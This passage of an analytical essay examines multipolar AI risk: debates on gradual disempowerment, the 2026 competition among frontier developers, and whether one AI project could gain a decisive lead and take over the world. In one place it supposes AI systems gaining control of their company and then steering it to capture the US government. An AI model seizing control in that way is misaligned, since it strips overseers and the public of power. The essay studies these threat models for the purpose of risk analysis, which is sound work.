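Kosoy also replied that although aligned systems might be bad at cooperating at first, their owners could ask them to design systems that cooperate better. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy wanted much more research on this, but thought it plausible that aligning one system with one user would be enough to solve the cooperation problem too.

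Shulman argued that governments would step in. He put the US economy at more than $20 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. A handful of powerful governments could force companies to slow down and could afford a high cost to do so. They already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. Aligned and very capable AI advisers would warn leaders that an uncontrolled race was going to kill them. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to the danger of nuclear war, because their own lives would be at stake.

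He concluded that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. But he acknowledged that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would be weaker if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single AI or group at no more than about 3%. He doubted that leaders would always notice the danger in time. In his example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on efficiency develops inside one of them. Each of its gains is too small to alarm anyone. By the time the gains add up to a serious advantage, the leaders can't suppress the culture, and the other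 society copies it to keep up. The AI in this example is aligned with the people who use it, but those people don't care enough about human survival.

Christiano asked why people who only want power would outcompete people who invest just as much but want a good future. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared goals cooperate more easily. Industries devoted to production in two rival countries might therefore work together better than the countries do.

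Christiano didn't see how this would happen. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and the market would favor manufacturers that sold their methods instead. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that cared about human welfare could make the same agreement, so this seems to be the weakest part of Critch's case.

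Another participant suggested a version of "Flash War" that depends less on misalignment. Leaders see that their AI systems are excellent at many tasks and wrongly assume the systems are also good at military bargaining. The systems make the same mistake and sincerely advise their leaders to threaten immediate retaliation. Shulman thought AI powerful enough for this role should be able to forecast the danger. That is reasonable, but AI abilities can be uneven, and a system might be much better at fighting a war than at predicting how one will start.

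### Would leaders hand over strategic decisions?

Critch's scenario requires boards and governments to give up close supervision of their AI. Drexler claims that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves, and if he is right, that would limit how much supervision they give up. He expects AI to take over tactical decisions in areas such as missile defense and financial trading, where a slow response can mean defeat. But an AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options and leave the choice to a person.

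A strategy that people take years to develop can still include very fast responses. US nuclear strategy has developed over decades but provides for immediate retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could quickly choose by instinct from a list of good options. Leaders could also approve plans that give AI a lot of freedom in extraordinary circumstances. Drexler calls the arguments that competition will make leaders give up strategic control "surprisingly weak."

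This is a persuasive reply to the claim that leaders must hand everything over, but the boards in Critch's scenario lose control through routine decisions. A board could approve the company's strategy every year without knowing the effects of thousands of individual deals. Whoever writes the list of options also strongly influences the choice. Drexler argues that AI can give useful advice without trying to manipulate the recipient, though he accepts that competition may favor systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

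He expects leaders to keep control partly because they won't be confident that AI will choose as they would. Better alignment would make them more confident, so it might encourage the delegation that worries Critch. But delegation need not be harmful in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

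### Which comes first?

Much of this dispute is about timing. If AI helps companies and governments bargain better while people are still in charge, those companies and governments can agree to keep supervising their systems and enforce the agreement. If competition removes human control first, the people who want an agreement may no longer be able to make their companies follow it. Aligned AI could speed up both processes, because a trustworthy system is a better negotiator and people would be more tempted to leave it unsupervised. Nobody in the 2021 discussion had evidence about which effect would be larger.

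Critch thought one more researcher would do more good by working on bargaining, cooperation and shared governance than by working on alignment. Companies already wanted their systems to follow instructions, while few safety researchers worked on cooperation. He also expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to benefit its owners, so progress on alignment might mostly lead to earlier releases. He wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to switch fields. He said he would change his advice if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

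Christiano pointed out that the companies in the Production Web try and fail to make their systems do what they want. He also noticed a tension in Critch's position. The boards in the scenario accept worse alignment in return for speed, so reliability alone can't determine what they deploy. Critch conceded that easier alignment would make this trade less tempting. Christiano thought that aligned AI systems would have much the same coordination problems as people, and that improving existing institutions would generally be more useful than most technical research on groups of agents.

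The condition that would change Critch's mind is about how hard companies try to align their systems. It doesn't address Christiano's main concern, because companies could try very hard for years without succeeding.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument without describing how everyone would die, although it treats extinction as plausible. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Citizens have some deliberate influence through voting and choosing what to buy, and some that comes from companies needing workers and governments needing taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, people could lose both kinds of influence.

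Governments funded mostly by oil are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing citizens and can be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its money from AI companies might behave the same way. With automated police and soldiers, it would also have less reason to fear protests or disobedience. Redistribution could give people an income, but it would make them more dependent on the state just as they were losing influence over it.

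Competition plays much the same role here as in the Production Web, since companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In a worse one, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. None of this requires AI systems to seek power, and each system may be following its instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes this as a second phase, in which people have solved alignment but must still keep control of the future while AI becomes increasingly more capable and competitive than they are.

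The most persuasive criticism is close to Christiano's. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If AI-run companies pay their owners, the owners can spend the money as they like, so the result should be a few very powerful people rather than a powerless humanity. The reader also asked why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to feed starving voters. Another reader, citing Kosoy's and Christiano's 2021 replies, thought the scenario implausible if aligning individual systems took few resources. One of the paper's authors was sympathetic to the first reader's points, but expected that the first assumption to fail would be that AI systems have no legal rights.

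This criticism narrows the paper's conclusion. A world run by a handful of shareholders could still be disastrous for everyone else, and aligning the shareholders' AI more closely with them would not help. An AI system's principal will also often be a company or a state rather than a person. A system could faithfully help such an institution grow while doing little for its employees or citizens.

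A third participant questioned Christiano's assumption that a terrible outcome shows the AI was misaligned with its user. People's preferences can conflict, as when someone wants a good long-term future but also wants to avoid upsetting colleagues or questioning cherished beliefs. An AI that respects those immediate wishes can be obedient and still leave its user much worse off. Developers could train it to give more weight to what people would want after careful thought, but trying to make users wiser is different from following their instructions. This is a serious problem for the hope that aligned advisers will produce cooperation, because leaders who receive an accurate warning may not want to act on it.

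In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a quite different objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger, and leave out how people interpret events, organize and resist. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without major conflict, and expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

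Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they give reasons it might fail. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Neither these reasons nor Jedlička's argument establishes whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička expects a wider range of possible futures, in which the growth of AI could slow, reverse or change direction suddenly.

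## How evenly is the AI frontier shared in 2026?

The multi-agent arguments depend on the assumption that several developers will have AI of similar strength. At the end of 2026, a few American companies have models of similar strength, and the best Chinese models are some months behind them. The size of that gap varies with the test, the date, and how one counts models that only their developers can use.

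### From one clear leader to four

On the Arena website, people give the same request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model *d* points ahead of another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, with ties counting as half a win.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's scored 1,117. With that 205-point lead, OpenAI's model would be expected to beat Google's about 76% of the time. By March 2026, only 22 points separated the first company from the fourth, so the leader's model would be expected to beat the fourth company's about 53% of the time.

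| Developer | Best Arena score, March 2026 | How often Anthropic's best model should beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |
| Mistral AI | 1,416 | 62% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 72% |

A vote on an everyday question may not show which model is better at long or difficult work. Arena also ranks models on their work as agents, where the differences were larger. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.6% above the average model, compared with 8.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.6% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

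### Leads have become shorter

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had found that no later model led for a third as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

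Counting leaders by model slightly overstates the competition between developers, because a developer's new model sometimes replaces its own earlier one. On Epoch AI's July estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead on March 5, 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it on April 23. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was in the lead later in July. OpenAI therefore led among public models for more than four months, although none of the three models had led for that long.

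The margins were often too small to mean much. In July, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. New test results can also change who led in the past. In the data Epoch AI published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out two weeks earlier, but in the July data Gemini was slightly behind.

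The lead also changed in the autumn, on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first in late July, with 61 points to 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Google only the seventh-ranked developer. Google then took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it in mid-November, according to PYMNTS. Fable 5.2 still led on December 3, on a related index that the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

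Which company ranks first can depend on the index. In late July, Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index and OpenAI led Epoch AI's. Changes in the lead are good evidence that several companies are close together, but they don't reliably show which one was ahead in a given week.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Recent estimates mostly put these models three to seven months behind closed ones. Besides Raschka's, the main estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a Mozilla report that Tom's Hardware summarizes in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

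| Published | What the estimate is based on | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
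| October 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | about 3 | Raschka |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they test different abilities. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity and spatial reasoning than on general indexes. AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July.

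The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

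Looking back in this way may also understate how long followers need to catch up. Epoch AI's four-month gap in May corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes more than six months. The two figures can differ because scores jump when developers release new models, so a closed model may have passed the follower's score only recently yet already be well above it.

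The gap between American and Chinese developers is similar to the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The two gaps differ because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. In March 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model on Arena was the closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 39 points behind the American leader, while the best open-weight model was 49 points behind. Stanford HAI describes the gap between the two countries as effectively closed, and a 39-point lead means winning only 56% of contests. But the gap was 5 points in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the best American model.

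The estimated gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, and the American frontier depends heavily on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put the model about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of its Epoch index score. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

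Kimi K3 looked even stronger in Moonshot's own results, beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Of those 35, 24 tested vision or agent work, and the list included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with six as his best guess.

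scaling01 also tried to forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The answer was between 6.6 and 12.5 months after the announcement. This may have come true near the early end of the range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared almost seven months after the announcement, scored higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used, and Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview by scaling01's estimate. But Chinese models tend to do better on Artificial Analysis's measures than on Epoch AI's, so a comparison on the Epoch index might give a later date.

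### What public scores can miss

Arena's voters may prefer an answer for its length or formatting. The AI Index uses scores adjusted for style, but developers can also adapt their models to the site. If they can test several versions privately and publish only the best, their scores will be too high. Research that Stanford HAI discusses also found that training on more conversations like Arena's improves results on tests derived from it. When every leading company does this, their scores could converge even if their models differ in other ways.

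Ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, so a strong model and a much stronger one can appear tied. Models may also have seen the questions during training, which raises their scores without making them more capable. Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't correct for this.

The strongest models may not appear in public comparisons. Anthropic's documentation says its employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, although scaling01 notes that they may have had an earlier version. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch index at 161. The best public model at the end of February scored about 156, and no public model reached 161 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23.

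Anthropic may therefore have been ahead of every public model for two months before a rival's release caught up. That doesn't prove it was ahead of OpenAI, which presumably also had its new model for some time before releasing it. Comparing the companies' real positions would require knowing what models each had internally on the same date.

Developers were still holding back models in the autumn. PYMNTS reports that in November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated faster progress than the company's own system card, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

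Secrecy probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. scaling01 suggests that American companies test their models more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the real gap, and that they were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but less is known about them.

### Computing power and chip supply

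Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025. It measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
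| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

No developer in this group had an overwhelming advantage, since even OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The ranking may have changed during 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

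The five developers together used about 6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI says more cautiously that their share was probably under half. Much of the world's AI hardware was therefore used for something other than training and running their models.

Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's total, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in computing power at around ten to one and argues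 that this produces a lead of about seven months in model capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google is also one of its closest competitors. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. One supplier's decision could affect several competing developers, so they are less independent than they appear on a leaderboard.

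The chips also come from few sources. Google gets almost four-fifths of its computing power from chips of its own design, while the other four large owners have bought most of theirs from Nvidia. Epoch AI reports, based on Nvidia's disclosures, that the company's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia chips paused.

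### A few close rivals and many followers

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked first on the general indexes described above in 2026. The order just below them is less stable. Meta had the lowest score of the eight developers on Arena in March, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third in September. Google went from seventh to first on that company's index in about two months. Both companies had enormous resources to help them recover. But the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai also ranked above Google in September, even though China as a whole had only a small fraction of the world's chips, so computing power doesn't fully determine a developer's position.

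AI use is spread more widely than the income from it. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten most heavily used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models. But closed models collected 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Trailing developers with so much less revenue may find it harder to pay for the next generation of models, which could affect whether the present gaps last.

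Publishing a model's weights does not put everyone at the frontier either, because most individuals and small companies can use the strongest open-weight models only by renting access from someone with the hardware. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points below.

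The frontier in 2026 is multipolar in that several companies could plausibly be first at any time, but it is far from a world where thousands of independent groups have comparable AI. Models well behind the leaders still matter because they can be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

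## Could one developer still gain a decisive lead?

The close race of 2026 is only indirect evidence against premise 2 of the single-system picture, because that premise is about what happens once AI starts to improve very fast. Bostrom expected gaps of a few months between developers before takeoff, and in his example of a lead that becomes decisive, the leader starts six months ahead.

The race is evidence against a stronger version of the premise, that any early lead grows by itself. GPT-4 led for about a year, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to extend its lead, yet three companies have since taken turns in first place. It is harder to judge whether leads will stay short when AI does most AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano debated a version of this question in 2019.

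### The argument from gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world. His argument had four steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world.
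2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. An AI company could keep one for several years.

He supported the first step mainly with military history. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. For the fourth step, he argued that a company can keep secrets better than a country. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial inventions from spreading abroad, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

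Christiano replied that a company that hoarded its inventions would fall behind. It would need to buy chips and other companies' technology, and competitors that sold their own inventions would have more money to spend on these. But he thought a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

Another participant objected that AI projects were too small. A project that spent a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double 17 times to match the rest of the world. OpenAI's planned $50 billion of spending on computing power in 2026 is about 1/2,600 of a $130 trillion world economy, so it would still have to double 11 times. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can take over, since Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny fraction of its resources.

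The objection about trade seems weaker now than it did in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without revealing how they built them, so they can earn money from their inventions while keeping them secret.

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he said none of his critics had noticed. Suppose AI researchers produce 10 useful ideas a month, and the leader has 360 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a month, the same 360 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,600.

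He concluded that if the leader produces only a small share of the field's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Projects that rely entirely on their own ideas are like identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and shortens the time between them.

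Part of the original argument survives the retraction. One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, the leader's 360 private ideas give it as much of an advantage after the speed-up as before, and its prospects depend on whether it adds to them faster than rivals catch up. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

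### How much is a three-month lead worth?

If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

A three-month lead can therefore be minor or very large, depending on the pace of progress. But each row holds the length of the lead fixed as progress accelerates, and Kokotajlo's correction explains why the lead may shrink. If something speeds everyone up at once, such as published research, a rival that was a quarter of a doubling behind stays a quarter of a doubling behind. At one doubling a month, that is a lead of about a week, and the leader is still only 1.19 times as capable as the rival. If each developer's own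 models drive its progress instead, the rival goes through the same acceleration three months later, so the lead stays three months long and the leader becomes eight times as capable.

The leader's capability lead can also grow or shrink. Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower, measured in doublings of capability. Suppose the follower closes a share *d* of the gap each month by copying, and the leader's better AI tools widen it by a share *r*. A month later the gap is *g* × (1 + *r* − *d*). If *d* is 20% and *r* is 5%, the gap halves in a little over four months. If *r* rises to 30%, the gap doubles in about seven months.

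So far, followers have mostly caught up faster than the leader has pulled ahead, which is why GPT-4's lead disappeared. Automating AI research should raise *r*, since a better model would speed up work on its successor. It might also raise *d*, because followers can use AI to reproduce other people's results. The race up to 2026 is little evidence of which effect will be larger.

### When does more capability mean more power?

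The formula doesn't show how much power a given capability ratio provides. It also isn't clear what "twice as capable" means. Scores on Epoch AI's index have no natural zero, so a model with twice another's score is not twice as good at anything in particular. Task length is easier to interpret. If the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold a year, as METR estimates, a developer with a three-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. A company whose AI can handle 18-hour tasks has a valuable advantage over one limited to 10-hour tasks, but that alone would not let it conquer the world.

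In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that if AI can do most labor, economic power will also depend heavily on the computing power available to run it. A country with a slightly weaker model and many more chips might then have the stronger economy.

Military power may depend more on thresholds. If AI helped a country find 90% of an enemy's missile submarines, the enemy could still retaliate with the rest. Slightly better AI might be enough to find them all and remove that threat. A 20% lead could therefore be decisive if it crossed such a threshold, even though an eightfold lead that fell short could be useless.

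Kokotajlo's historical comparisons have a related weakness. He suggested that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would probably have beaten the rest of the world. A reader replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. An AI developer would likewise need factories, materials and time to build what its AI designed, however good the designs were.

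A takeover might not require any of that. Kokotajlo was mostly imagining a company that gains control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI systems had gained control of the company. The company would then have the government's army and factories without building its own. This makes it hard to name a capability ratio below which a lead is safe.

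### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

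METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The article adds that this estimate might be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second reason is harder to accept for the industry as a whole, since Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up in 2024.

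METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

Other measures of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. Its earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), criticized a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

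Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

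OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

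People still supply most of the important ideas. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on initial training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. One researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

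The same article gives a much smaller acceleration for OpenAI than METR found at Anthropic. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. The two companies' results use different indexes and starting points, so they don't show that Anthropic is improving almost twice as fast as OpenAI. OpenAI's best public model was second only to Anthropic's in September, which would be surprising if such a large difference had lasted most of a year.

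### What could make the gap grow?

A leader has the advantage of private access to its newest models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. OpenAI released Astra in September, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company was already running experiments with it in July and August.

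The size of this advantage depends on how much faster the leader's research is than its rival's. If the leader works at speed *s*₁ and the rival at *s*₂ for *t* months, the lead grows by *t* × (*s*₁/*s*₂ − 1) months, measured as the time the rival would need to catch up at its own pace. Suppose a withheld model lets the leader work at twice the speed of unaided people, while the rival's tools let it work at 1.6 times the unaided speed. After six months, the leader has gained only a month and a half. If the speeds were 10 and 4 times the unaided speed, it would have gained nine months.

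The ratio between the leading companies is probably closer to the first example now. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering by about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies could be accelerating rapidly without either gaining on the other.

Secrecy makes it harder for followers to close the gap. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the company's acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity. Kokotajlo's original argument required this kind of hoarding. Secrecy can also hide how large a lead has become. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*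 reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

Revenue growth could also widen the gap. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If both rates lasted one more year, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's, and it could buy more computing power. But growth that fast can't continue for long, and Anthropic would have to find suppliers with enough chips to sell or rent.

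Computing power matters more if the best research ideas work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports evidence that much of the measured improvement in training efficiency may come from a handful of methods whose benefits grow with computing power. A small developer that copied such a method would gain less from it than a large one. Better data may account for most of the rest, and a company can keep its data private. Epoch AI stresses that such estimates are very uncertain and that some change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

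A government could create a large lead more quickly by merging several developers into one project. In December 2025, the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using about six times as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned. A state project could also avoid Christiano's objection that hoarders run out of money, because taxes would pay for it. Kokotajlo raised this possibility in 2019, and Christiano's doubts were mainly about private companies. A merger seems the most plausible way for one project to get far ahead before AI research is fully automated, although it would also clearly warn other countries.

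### What could keep the gap small?

Competitors can learn a lot from a product they can use. They can see which abilities are possible and try to reproduce them, and they can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Withholding a model prevents this, but the developer gives up the revenue from selling it. A developer that needs sales revenue to buy its next generation of chips can't withhold everything for long.

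Researchers also carry knowledge to rivals when they change employers. This works well while people supply the main ideas, as they still seem to at OpenAI. If models come to produce most of the ideas, a departing employee may understand less of the company's knowledge. Automation that speeds up the leader could therefore also weaken one of the main ways rivals catch up.

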